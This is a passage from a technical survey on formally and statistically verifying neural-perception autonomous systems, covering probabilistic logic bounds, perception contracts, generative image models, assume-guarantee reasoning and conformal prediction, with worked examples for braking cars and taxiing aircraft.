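### Carrying the proof through the rules

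In a hybrid system, engineers want to know whether a small change in the image can alter the core's conclusion. Manginas and colleagues answer this for systems in which networks supply probabilities and logical rules combine them, as in DeepProbLog. They convert the rules into a formula that uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A verification tool can then treat the networks and the formula as one calculation and propagate bounds from the pixels to the conclusion.

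In their driving example, two networks receive the same image from a dashboard camera. One estimates the probability that there is a red light and the probability that there is a car in front. The other chooses between braking and accelerating, and its two probabilities add up to 1. The rule is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The probability that the system obeys it is

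P = brake + (1 − red) × (1 − car) × accelerate

The system counts as obeying the rule if P is above 0.5. Suppose the bounds show that, for all small changes to an image, "brake" is at least 0.6, "accelerate" at least 0.2, "red" at most 0.7 and "car" at most 0.9. Then P is at least 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.606, and the proof succeeds.

To calculate exact bounds for the formula, a tool may have to try every combination of highest and lowest values, which takes exponentially longer as the number of network outputs grows. The interval method avoids this and still proves almost as many cases robust. In a test of adding handwritten digits, it proved 76.7% of five-digit sums robust, compared with 78.3% with exact bounds for the logic. For two-digit sums, both methods reached 90.6%. The share falls as sums get longer because an error in any digit can make the total wrong.

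Results on real dashboard images were much weaker. The two networks were 97.2% and 96.3% accurate on test images of 240 by 320 pixels. If each pixel value could change by 0.00001, the tool proved that the system would still obey the rule for 96.8% of the images. The share fell to 82.6% at 0.0001, 6.2% at 0.0005, and zero at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, even 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. Loose bounds may account for much of the decline, and Manginas and colleagues expect that networks trained for verification would do much better. Each image took less than a tenth of a second, so computing time is not the problem.

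A more basic limitation is that the method checks the rule against the networks' own estimates. Suppose the light is red, but the first network gives a red light and a car in front probabilities of only 0.1 each, and the second gives "accelerate" a probability of 0.9. Then P = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.83. The car drives through a red light, and the calculation counts this as obeying the rule. Tighter bounds would not help, because the formula has no term for the actual colour of the light.

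### Translating metres into network inputs

Even when everyone agrees on what a network should do, the proof about the core and the proof about the network may use different languages. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, split the proof for a hybrid system into three steps:

1. The whole system is safe if the component behaves in a stated way.
2. The component behaves in that way if its network has a certain mathematical property.
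3. The trained network has that property.

Proof assistants, programs that check every inference in a mathematical argument, are well suited to the first step. But the largest network anyone has verified entirely inside one has only a few hundred neurons. Specialised tools can carry out the third step for much larger networks but can't reason about the rest of the system. Neither is suited to the second step. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for it the "embedding gap". In practice, people write the same requirement separately for the training software, the verification tool and the proof assistant, and trust that the versions match.

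Their example is a car that has to stay on a straight road 6 metres wide in a changing cross-wind. A network receives the current and previous readings of the car's sideways position, s and s′, and outputs a change in sideways velocity, v. The proof that the car stays on the road requires v + 2s − s′ to lie between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre.

The software rescales the readings before they reach the network, so that −4 metres becomes 0 and 4 metres becomes 1. The limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625, and half of the requirement becomes the question of whether any permitted inputs give 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75. Few engineers would recognise this as the original requirement. If a colleague later changed the scaling to run from −5 to 5 metres, the verification tool could go on proving a statement that no longer matched the car. With Vehicle, engineers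 write the requirement once, in metres, and the program generates the versions for training, the verification tool and the proof assistant.

This solves the problem when a formula connects the physical quantity to the network's input, as the scaling does here. With a camera, the pixel values produced by an obstacle 30 metres ahead depend on the light, the weather, the lens and the obstacle's paint, and nobody has a complete formula for that. In the cross-wind example, the network only controls the car. The car's position comes from a sensor that Daggitt and colleagues assume is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres. If a camera and a second network supplied the position, that error bound would be a perception assumption like the braking car's, and Vehicle offers no way to prove it.

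### Attacks on hybrid systems

A symbolic core might also make a system harder to fool, even when nobody can prove anything about its network. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of models. Both models in a pair began with the same type of network, but one produced its answer with further learned layers and the other with hand-written rules in Scallop, a programming language that lets developers train a network through the rules attached to it.

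The simulated attacker knew everything about each model, including its rules, and made small changes to the inputs to cause errors. Richards and colleagues measured attack success as the share of a model's original accuracy that the attack removed. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, attack success is 50%. The ranges in the table cover hybrid models that considered different numbers of possible explanations for each answer.

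| Task | Accuracy, all-neural | Accuracy, hybrid | Attack success, all-neural | Attack success, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add five handwritten digits | 28% | 96–97% | 99% | 10–11% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 98% | 98–99% | 31% | 7–9% |
| Classify small photographs | 77% | 71–72% | 97% | 94–97% |
| Identify leaves | 86% | 81–85% | 60% | 68–79% |
| Recognise spoken words | 86% | 85–88% | 66% | 81–87% |
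| Decide whether a path joins two dots | 73% | 73% | 71% | 97–99% |

The striking result in the first row is a weak comparison because the all-neural model had barely learned to add. The second row is better evidence because both models were almost always right before the attack. Here the rules reduced attack success from 31% to less than 10%. An all-neural model has to learn to count as well as to read digits, and an attacker can exploit weaknesses in both. The hybrid model counts exactly, so an attacker can only target its digit reading.

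In the other four tasks, the hybrid models were usually easier to fool, and at best slightly harder. For photographs, the rules linked concepts such as "is transportation" to classes such as ships and planes, but a network still had to recognise these concepts in the pixels. In the dots task, the hybrid models had learned internal symbols that didn't correspond to the real dots and lines.

These results come from particular attacks, so a low success rate doesn't prove that a better attack would fail. The size of the permitted changes also differed between tasks, so it makes sense to compare figures only within a row. Still, the pattern fits the braking car. The car's rule calculates the stopping distance exactly, so an attacker can't corrupt that part, but a false distance estimate goes straight into the calculation.

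### A generated runway

To prove more than robustness around individual images, researchers need a description of the images a system will receive. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established mathematical method for describing the wide range of real-world images a system might receive. A common substitute is a generative model, a network that produces artificial images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) used one for an aircraft-taxiing task that is now a standard benchmark, usually called TaxiNet.

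In this task, a small aircraft taxis down a runway at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. The images come from a flight simulator. The software crops each image and reduces it to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from these 128 values, and the two estimates determine the steering angle. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline and should move towards it.

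Katz and colleagues trained a generator on 10,000 of these images. It produces an image from the aircraft's true position and heading and two more numbers that account for other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. They then fed the generator's output into the perception network. The combined network has 4 inputs instead of 128, and two of them, position and heading, are physical quantities that engineers can use to state a safety requirement.

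Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause. They used these angles to find every cell the aircraft could reach in the next step, then repeated the process. If no sequence of steps from a cell leads off the runway, that cell is safe.

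The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as its initial heading error is reasonably small. If the error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there. The analysis was inconclusive for starting points near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, and in many of these cases the aircraft probably has no time to turn.

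Unlike calculations with per-frame error rates, this kind of proof does not require frames to be independent. It allows for the worst generated image at every step, so it covers both persistent and intermittent errors. Later analyses of TaxiNet use measured error probabilities instead and lose this worst-case guarantee.

The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce, and the researchers partly decide which images those are. Katz and colleagues found that the generator often drew images with odd flaws when the two extra numbers were near the ends of their range, from −1 to 1, so they sensibly limited the range to between −0.8 and 0.8 before running the proof. The training images also came from a single 200-metre stretch of runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day for future work. Watson and colleagues found that darkness alone can make a taxiing network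 far less accurate.

Katz and colleagues checked how much the generator leaves out by calculating the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could produce. This showed that one version of the generator, which they rejected, missed large parts of the centreline's dashes. But a small distance between two images doesn't guarantee similar outputs from the network, because tiny changes to an image can cause large errors. A stronger argument would need a proof that the aircraft steers safely for every image within a certain distance of a generated one, and evidence that real images stay within that distance. Katz and colleagues suggest combining generated variation with pixel noise as a next step, which would provide part of this argument.

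### Adding the sun

The generator's two extra numbers have no clear physical meaning, so a proof for values between −0.8 and 0.8 doesn't establish whether the same result holds at an airport at dusk. Akinwande and colleagues address this in the braking benchmark with what they call a stochastic world model, a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities. In the colour version of the benchmark, the only extra input is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees above the horizon, so the proof covers a range of lighting that people can understand and check.

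The model, trained on simulated drives, has only about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.9 million for the generator in earlier work, yet its images are more realistic. It scored 0.82 for structural similarity on new frames, where 1 is a perfect match, while the older generator scored 0.49. The choice of generator also matters for the proof, because with the older one the colour benchmark didn't fit in the memory of a high-end graphics processor.

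With the new model, Akinwande and colleagues proved that the car always stops in time in 4,677 of the 10,000 cells of starting distances and speeds, and found crashes in 3,498. The other 1,825 remained open, nearly all because the researchers hadn't analysed them yet. The work took 550 hours on graphics processors, and they estimate that finishing it would take about 3,600 hours in total. They settled every cell for the grayscale version, which used an older generator whose extra numbers have no physical meaning.

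More accurate perception networks can also be harder to verify. Akinwande and colleagues compared three networks, giving a verification tool about 10 hours of computing time for each. The tool verified 120 cells for a simple network with an average error of 0.38 metres, but only 10 for a larger, more modern network with an average error of 0.17 metres. A developer who wants a proof may therefore have to choose the less accurate network. This could be the wrong choice for safety, because the proof doesn't cover the real camera, while the network's larger error may well carry over to it.

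The model has an input for the sun's height but none for rain, fog, a dirty lens or an unusual obstacle, and all of its training images are simulated. The model's images differ visibly even from the simulator's, with a similarity of 0.82. Akinwande and colleagues also don't claim that their bounds account for every rounding error in the software that calculates them.

### When the modelled sensor leaves something out

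Lidar shows how a sensor model can differ from the real sensor. Its geometry is simpler than a camera's, so engineers can calculate from basic physics how far each laser pulse should travel before it hits a wall. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments with a one-tenth-scale racing car that steered round a track by lidar. The researchers had verified the car's learned controllers in simulation, but the car had accidents on a real track. Shiny surfaces reflected some laser pulses away, which made the lidar readings look as if there were gaps in the wall. When the researchers covered those surfaces, the car had significantly fewer accidents.

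The proof was correct for the simulated sensor, but the simulation left out reflections, which the controllers hadn't learned to handle. Verification could not have revealed the omission because the tool analyzed only the model.

Waite and colleagues respond by keeping the physical model and adding a second model of the noise, which they train on real measurements. A generative network can reproduce gradual effects well, such as blur or a change in contrast. To reproduce a sudden jump, such as one caused by a reflection, it would also have to produce all the values in between, and verification would spend computation on readings that never occur. For reflections, they instead train a classifier to predict which readings will be corrupted, and set those readings to the lidar's maximum range. With this noise included and a component added to clean up the readings before they reach the controller,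 they verified that the car gets round the track safely.

This covers a known source of error on a track where the researchers had already collected data. A new kind of surface could still produce readings that neither model includes. Waite and colleagues judge the noise model by comparing how the controller behaves with real and modelled readings, because a difference in individual readings or pixels may not affect the car. If only the effect on the controller matters, engineers may not need realistic images and can try to bound the network's error directly, which is the idea behind perception contracts.

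## Perception contracts that bound the network's error

It is easy to state that a car must not hit an obstacle, even though nobody can define an obstacle in pixels. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) argue that engineers may not need a formal specification of a learned component and should instead specify precisely what the whole system must do. Their example is a self-driving car that has to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This requirement doesn't refer to a network, and it would stay the same if the carmaker replaced the camera with lidar. The 2024 position paper on guaranteed safety that Russell co-authored also argues that engineers can define safety for a whole autonomous vehicle even when they can't define correct object detection.

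Engineers still need some requirement for the network itself to test it separately. Seshia and colleagues suggest that this requirement can be approximate and inferred from data. A perception contract is one such requirement. It relates the network's output to the truth, for example the estimated distance to the true distance, without referring to pixels. Watson and colleagues list contracts as one of three approaches to verifying systems with neural perception. The other two are modeling the sensor and verifying the network behind it, as in the TaxiNet proof, and describing the perception module's errors with probabilities.

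### Two conditions

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, give a formal definition. Let x be the true state of the system, such as the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle, and let e be the environment, such as the light and the weather. The camera and the network together output o(x, e). A contract M assigns a set of allowed outputs M(x) to each state x, and it has to meet two conditions:

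1. Conformance: o(x, e) is in M(x) for every state x and every environment e under consideration.
2. Sufficiency: the system is safe even if the perception module may output anything in M(x) at every step. (The paper calls this "correctness".)

Either condition is easy to meet alone. If M(x) contains every possible number, all networks conform, but the car isn't safe, because M(x) then allows an output of "500 metres" for an obstacle just ahead. If M(x) contains only the exact distance, the car is safe, but no real network conforms.

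If a contract meets both conditions, the real system is safe. The real system starts in a state that the analysis of M covers. Because the network conforms, its output is one that M allows, so the real system moves to a state that the system with M could also have reached. The same argument applies to every later step. Since every state the system with M can reach is safe, the real system stays safe too.

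The network has to conform in every state the system can reach. Li, Yang and colleagues argue that engineers can start with a very crude overestimate of these states, which avoids the circularity of having to list them before proving that none is unsafe. For the braking car, engineers could demand conformance at all distances up to 60 metres and all speeds up to 30 metres per second. This range includes states from which a crash is certain, and the proof then shows that the car never enters them. The disadvantage is that the network has to perform well even in states that never occur.

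### A contract for the braking car

The car's rule applies the brakes fully whenever the estimated distance is no more than the stopping distance plus 5 metres. Suppose the car otherwise keeps its speed and the network never overestimates the distance by more than ε metres. The car can still stop in time as long as its slack, the true distance minus the stopping distance, is positive.

If the slack is 5 − ε or less, the estimate is at most the stopping distance plus 5 metres, so the car brakes. It can therefore fail to brake only while the slack is more than 5 − ε. At a speed of v, each frame without braking costs v/20 metres of slack, while full braking costs none. The slack thus always stays above 5 − ε − v/20, and the car is safe if

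ε ≤ 5 − v/20

This allows an error of 4 metres at 20 metres per second and 3.5 metres at the benchmark's top speed of 30. A contract that works at every speed is therefore

M(d) = all estimates up to d + 3.5 metres

There is no lower limit, since underestimates only make the car brake early, but a missed obstacle breaks the contract.

Establishing whether the network meets this contract is harder. The benchmark's networks are far more accurate than this on average, but a network with an average error of 0.38 metres could still be wrong by more than 3.5 metres in over 10% of frames if its error were close to zero in the rest. Engineers would have to look at the largest overestimates, at every distance and in every kind of light.

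### Staying in lane

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) presents contracts for a simulated electric car that must stay within 2 metres of the centre of its lane. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in the camera image. Other software then calculates the car's distance from the centre and its heading error, and a standard formula converts these two values into a steering angle.

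The researchers divided the car's possible positions and headings into as many as 160 cells. For each cell, they collected at least 300 simulated images and fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's typical output from the true values, including any consistent bias. They then calculated the largest circle around this prediction that contained no output leading to a bad steering command. These circles form the contract, and their size depends on how much error the controller can tolerate, so the contract is sufficient by design. A program-checking tool confirmed this for a version of the controller written in C. Afterward, the researchers counted how many of the network's outputs fell inside the circles.

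With the smallest cells, more than 90% of the network's outputs fell within the contract's bounds in several cells. The share was higher for two-lane roads alone than for a mixture of two-, four- and six-lane roads, because the network's outputs varied less. But few outputs fell within the bounds in a band of cells that included those where the car is in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead.

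The definition of a bad command caused this. To prove that the car never leaves its lane, Hsieh and colleagues required that a combined measure of its position and heading errors never increase from one step to the next. When the car is perfectly placed, this measure is zero and almost any misjudgement increases it, so the circle shrinks to nearly a point even though the car is in no danger. The band also covers states in which the car is off-centre but already heading back, because the two errors then cancel out in the measure. With a different measure, the band shrank to a spot around the centre. A similar pattern appeared for a robot that drives between rows of corn or tobacco.

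A failure to find a useful contract can thus mean that the proof's requirements are too strict, even if the perception module is good enough for the task. Conversely, Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading a 90% share as a 90% probability of safety, because they sampled positions, roads and lighting evenly, and a real car doesn't encounter them in those proportions.

### Landing by camera

If a network performs too badly in some conditions, engineers can exclude those conditions from the contract. Li, Yang and colleagues automated this exclusion for an aircraft that lands using a camera. A network marks key points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation derives the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The researchers simulated the flight but used the actual perception software. During the approach, which begins 2.3 kilometres from touchdown, the aircraft must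 stay inside a series of shrinking boxes or abandon the landing.

The procedure samples the network's outputs across states and lighting conditions, and fits a range around the typical output in each state so that the ranges contain a chosen share of all outputs, here at least 90%. It then calculates every path the aircraft could take if perception may output anything in these ranges. If all paths stay inside the boxes, the contract is sufficient. If some might leave, the procedure splits the starting positions into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions in which perception is poor, and fits a new contract. If at some moment every path is outside the boxes, it reports a counterexample.

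For starting altitudes of 118 to 122 metres, the procedure found a sufficient contract after 12 rounds, and 92.4% of the sampled outputs conformed to it. The procedure had removed many of the very dim and very bright conditions. It had also removed a less obvious region where the background light was almost normal and the sun was 14 to 23 degrees from the direction of the runway. Glare in that region kept the network from finding the key points. Perception was reliable when the sun was at the same angle but the background light was much dimmer.

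Simulated flights supported these boundaries. All 30 landings in the remaining conditions met the requirement, whereas 8 of 10 in the excluded conditions violated it. When Li, Yang and colleagues allowed a wider range of starting positions, with altitudes from 100 to 140 metres, the procedure found no contract and reported a counterexample instead. All 30 simulated landings from that set of positions and conditions failed.

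In a second test, a racing drone flew through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulation of the researchers' laboratory. Its perception was so sensitive to fog and darkness that the researchers lowered the share of samples required to meet the contract from 90% to 70%. After 23 rounds, the procedure found a contract that 72.4% of the samples met, but the contract covered only a region around clear, bright conditions. The drone stayed on course in all 20 simulated flights within that region and went off course in 19 of 20 flights outside it.

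This map of conditions may be more useful in practice than the proof. Engineers must define an operational design domain for any such system, and few would have guessed that a moderately low sun hurts in normal light but helps in dim light.

### The weakest assumption that keeps a system safe

Engineers can also leave the network out of the analysis and calculate exactly which errors the core can tolerate. For the braking car, the result is much more lenient than a limit of 3.5 metres at all distances. At 20 metres per second, the car has to start braking by the time the obstacle is 26 metres away, because waiting one more frame would use up the last metre of slack. So whenever the true distance is 26 metres or less, the estimate has to be 30 metres or less. If the network breaks this rule even once at that speed, the car can no longer stop in time. At greater distances, the network may output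 any number or miss the obstacle. Together with matching limits for other speeds, this is the weakest perception assumption that keeps the car safe.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) automates the calculation and applies it to an aircraft-taxiing system with a TaxiNet network. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction. The method uses assume-guarantee reasoning, analysing the controller and the aircraft under an assumption about the camera and network.

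The method finds the assumption using a simplified model in which position and heading each have a small number of possible values. It lets the network output anything and marks every sequence that ends in a violation. It then works backwards, marking each output after which the network could no longer prevent a violation. The sequences without a mark form the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that this assumption is the weakest possible, meaning that any perception module that satisfies it keeps the modelled system safe, and any module that doesn't can lead to a violation.

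In the coarsest version, position and heading have three values each, so the network has nine possible outputs. Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the centreline and pointing further right. Three outputs are then acceptable because each makes the controller turn the aircraft left. One is correct, one gets only the position wrong, and one gets only the heading wrong.

The effect of this tolerance is easy to calculate, because Păsăreanu and colleagues publish error rates that they measured by running a network on 11,108 images. When the aircraft is in this situation, the network gets the position right 60.2% of the time and the heading right 51.6% of the time. If these errors are independent, as the researchers' model assumes, both values are right in only 31% of cases. But the output is acceptable in

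0.398 × 0.516 + 0.602 × (0.377 + 0.516) ≈ 74%

of cases, where 0.398 is the chance that the network places the aircraft in the centre and 0.377 the chance that it reports a straight heading. In the other 26%, the controller's next command leads directly to a violation in this coarse model. A requirement based on safety is therefore much fairer to the network than one based on accuracy, but this network is still far from meeting it.

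The assumptions are small enough for people to read, at least in coarse models. With nine outputs, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 303 outputs, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and a laptop needs about 80 seconds to calculate it. These figures are for an assumption that refers only to the network's outputs, so the system can check it while running, without knowing the aircraft's true position, and abort when the outputs become potentially dangerous. This version has to be stricter than one that also refers to the true position, because it must allow for every position that fits the outputs so far. In the researchers' model, the aircraft with this check never violates the safety requirements. But the probability of an abort approaches 1 the longer it runs, though much more slowly with the more accurate of two networks.

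### Correcting the network while the system runs

A contract lists the outputs that are allowed for a given true state. A running system has the opposite problem: it knows the output and needs to know which true states are possible. Engineers can answer this by inverting the contract:

M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y is in M(x)

The braking car crashed because its network overestimated every distance by 6.5 metres. A contract that allows such errors isn't sufficient to make the original braking rule safe, but its inverse still bounds the true distance. If the estimate is 36 metres, the obstacle is at least 29.5 metres away. A cautious core acts as if the distance were 29.5 metres, so at 20 metres per second it brakes immediately and the car stops in time. If the estimate was accurate, the car brakes about 6 metres earlier than necessary.

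*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes an inverse contract for a real quadcopter that has to find and land on a pad. The contract is a small neural network. The researchers tested it by flying the quadcopter manually until it had measured the pad's position about 300 times. The perception errors came mainly from poor synchronisation between the camera and the laboratory's motion-tracking system.

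*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tested the idea on simulated cruise control, in which a car must stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Three tracks, six weather conditions and three controllers were combined into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With two neural networks detecting vehicles and lanes, it was safe in only 9, all in clear weather. In the other 45, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane.

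The researchers then added a correction step. They trained another network on three hours of simulated driving to output a range of possible true states for each observation. The correction step picks the riskiest of these states, for example the one with the shortest distance to the vehicle ahead, and the controller acts as if it were true. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average to finish than with perfect perception.

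Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system stays safe whenever the network conforms to the contract. In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the true state sometimes fell outside the calculated range, which violates the contract. In a separate test on new data, the range included the true state 91.2% of the time, which is too low for a safety guarantee, especially if the misses are concentrated in the same bad weather.

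The proof also assumes that an action that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in the less risky ones. This is plausible for braking, since a car that brakes hard enough to stop for an obstacle 20 metres away will also stop for one at 30. It is less plausible for steering. If the car could be near either edge of its lane, no single steering command is correct for both positions.

### Proved safety, tested conformance

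Sufficiency is a mathematical statement about a model, and a computer can check it for every case the model contains. Conformance concerns the camera, the network and the surroundings, and researchers in the lane-keeping, landing and cruise-control studies tested it only on samples. In each study, some of the network's outputs fell outside the contract. The theorem that combines the two conditions requires all outputs to conform, so strictly speaking it doesn't apply to any of these systems as a whole.

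The landing study shows how large this gap can be. In 30 simulated landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 outputs conformed to the contract, which leaves about 14 per landing that did not. All 30 landings were nevertheless safe, and only one left the region that the analysis had calculated. The control loop evidently compensated for most of the errors, as the braking car does when it misjudges a distant obstacle. But this was observed in simulation and does not follow from the proof, and 30 safe landings out of 30 are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%.

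More samples would narrow the uncertainty, but only for conditions like those sampled. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes sense only if the system encounters the same distribution of states and environments they used to build the contract. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore combines a safety analysis with a separate check of whether its model fits the place where the system will run, and the resulting guarantee is probabilistic.

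For some objects, however, researchers can prove a limit on the network's error. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, do so for flat objects of known shape, such as stop signs and runway markings. From the object's geometry and the camera's specifications, they calculate exactly which pixels the object should cover from any camera position. Unlike the runway generator in the TaxiNet proof, this image model involves no training. They then test the network on a regular grid of camera positions and angles, and calculate how much larger the error could be between grid points:

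error limit = ε + (η + δ)(L₁L₂ + 1)

Here ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid spacing. L₁ limits how fast the image can change as the camera moves, and L₂ limits how fast the network's estimate can change with the image. The term δ allows for camera positions so close together that they produce the same image. Between grid points, the image and the estimate can only change by a limited amount, so the result also covers untested positions. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) likewise calculates bounds on the images that each state can produce, and uses them to verify visual controllers on standard control tasks.

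The error limit that Santa Cruz and colleagues prove could replace sampling as the evidence for conformance, but only if the object is fully visible and the image is pure black and white and differs from the calculated image by no more than a limited amount of pixel noise. In a test with real images of a traffic sign, the network's errors stayed within the proven limit. Engineers would still have to test whether dirt or rain keeps the image within the permitted noise. The conditions are also hard to meet for the braking car, which has to stop for any obstacle, including ones whose shape nobody knows in advance.

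## Statistical bounds on perception error

Engineers can calculate a limit on the network's error for flat signs and runway markings, but for a fallen branch or a parked lorry they have to measure the errors on sample images for which they know the true distance. In a formal analysis, they can use these measurements to assign a probability to every possible error and calculate the chance that the whole system fails. Or they can use conformal prediction to find an error limit that holds with a chosen probability, then prove that the system is safe as long as the limit holds. Both methods give a result such as "at least 95% of runs are safe", which depends on the sample resembling what the system encounters later.

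### From a table of errors to a chance of failure

A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often the network gave each answer in each true situation. Suppose a taxiing aircraft is always near either the centreline or the edge of the taxiway, and engineers test its network on 1,000 images of each situation.

| True position | Network outputs "centre" | Network outputs "edge" |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 980 | 20 |
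| Edge | 100 | 900 |

The controller goes straight when the perception network outputs "centre" and makes a correction when it outputs "edge". An unnecessary correction moves the aircraft from the centre to the edge, and going straight at the edge takes it off the taxiway. So at each step, an aircraft at the centre has a 2% chance of moving to the edge, and an aircraft at the edge has a 90% chance of returning to the centre and a 10% chance of leaving the taxiway. This is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state.

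Let c<sub>n</sub> and e<sub>n</sub> be the probabilities that the aircraft is at the centre or the edge after n steps. Then

c<sub>n+1</sub> = 0.98c<sub>n</sub> + 0.9e<sub>n</sub>

e<sub>n+1</sub> = 0.02c<sub>n</sub>

The probability that the aircraft has left the taxiway after n steps is 1 − (c<sub>n</sub> + e<sub>n</sub>). For an aircraft that starts at the centre, this is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2% after two steps and 17.7% after 100. Neither figure can be inferred from the network's average accuracy of 94%. The calculation treats errors as independent, so it can badly underestimate the risk if errors persist from one step to the next.

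*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to the TaxiNet taxiing task, with five possible positions and three possible headings. It replaces the camera and the network with measured error rates. The size of the resulting model depends on the number of positions and headings, not the size of the network, so a laptop can analyse 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

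An aircraft that is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead should keep going straight, but the published numbers show that the controller does this only 61% of the time. In 27% of cases, perception errors make it turn right. The aircraft is then right of the centreline and pointing right, and there is a 3.7% chance that it turns right again and exceeds the heading limit of 35 degrees. The chance of exceeding this limit within two steps from this starting position is therefore about 1%.

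The network is also least accurate where errors are most dangerous. It gets the position right in 84% of images taken near the centreline, but in only 25% of those from the far left and 36% from the far right. Păsăreanu and colleagues think this is because the training images came mainly from aircraft following the centreline. The overall accuracy of 62% is not very informative, because it depends on how many test images come from each position. The Markov chain avoids this problem by using a separate error rate for each position.

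### Uncertainty in the measured rates

Measured error rates are estimates. In the two-state example, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is 1.2% to 3.1% for 20 errors in 1,000 images, and 8.2% to 12.0% for 100 errors. The probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within 100 steps is 9% if both rates are at the bottom of their ranges and 30% if both are at the top. Reporting only the 17.7% calculated from the measured rates omits this uncertainty.

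Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated such ranges for TaxiNet, but they couldn't go beyond a horizon of four steps within a two-hour time limit. They also left out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never classified the aircraft as pointing right in 2,101 images where it was pointing left. But if an error doesn't occur in n independent trials, its probability p could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, because (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> falls to 0.05 at roughly that value. Here the limit is 0.14% per image.

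The emergency-braking study *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* builds uncertainty about the detection rate into its model. The researchers divided the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculated a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. To be 95% confident that 20 intervals are all correct, engineers need 99.75% confidence in each one. The detection rate can also vary within a bin, since an obstacle is usually easier to detect at 31 metres than at 35. To account for this, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the data and widened each interval by the amount the curve changes across the bin. Using wider bins puts more data in each one, but the intervals then have to be widened more.

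They collected 181,000 detection results in simulated approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. Then they let the braking system handle 500 approaches from 50 metres at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed in 330 of them. The predicted range for the chance of a safe stop was consistent with this result for every bin width they tried, while predictions based on the raw detection rates were never consistent with it.

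This is good evidence that the widening matters, but the guarantee assumes that the detection rate varies no more within a bin than the fitted curve does. Both sets of runs also used the same simulator and the same obstacle, a red Toyota Prius.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't require engineers to list the possible situations or errors. For the braking car, they could take one frame from each of 1,000 drives, record how far the network overestimated the distance, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. The error limit is then the kth smallest, where

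k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here n is the number of errors, α is the accepted risk that a new error exceeds the limit, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 errors and a risk of 1%, the formula gives 990.99 before rounding, so the limit is the 991st smallest error.

The formula follows from a counting argument. If the new frame comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. Only ten of these places are above the 991st smallest old error, so the risk of exceeding that error is at most 10/1,001, or just under 1%. Engineers don't need to know the network's internals or the shape of the error distribution.

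The 1% is an average over all the samples the engineers might have collected. If their sample happens to contain few large errors, the limit will be too low. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a stricter version of the guarantee that allows for this. With a sample of 1,000 errors, it gives 95% confidence that the true risk is at most about 1.6%.

A bigger difficulty is that a system has to be safe for a whole run, not just a single frame. For 95% confidence over 100 steps, the union bound allows a risk of only 0.05% per step. The formula then requires at least 1,999 recorded runs, because with fewer runs, k would be larger than n. Even with 1,999 runs, the limit at each step is the largest error recorded at that step. For a half-hour drive with 36,000 frames, engineers would need 719,999 recorded drives.

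Developers can avoid most of this burden by treating each run as one observation, recording only its largest error and applying the formula to these maximum errors. For 95% confidence, 19 runs are enough to obtain a limit, regardless of how many frames each contains. Errors within a run can be correlated in any way, because the counting argument relies only on comparisons between whole runs. The disadvantage is that a single bad frame sets the score for its run, and the proof has to allow for an error of that size in every frame.

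### Different limits in different places

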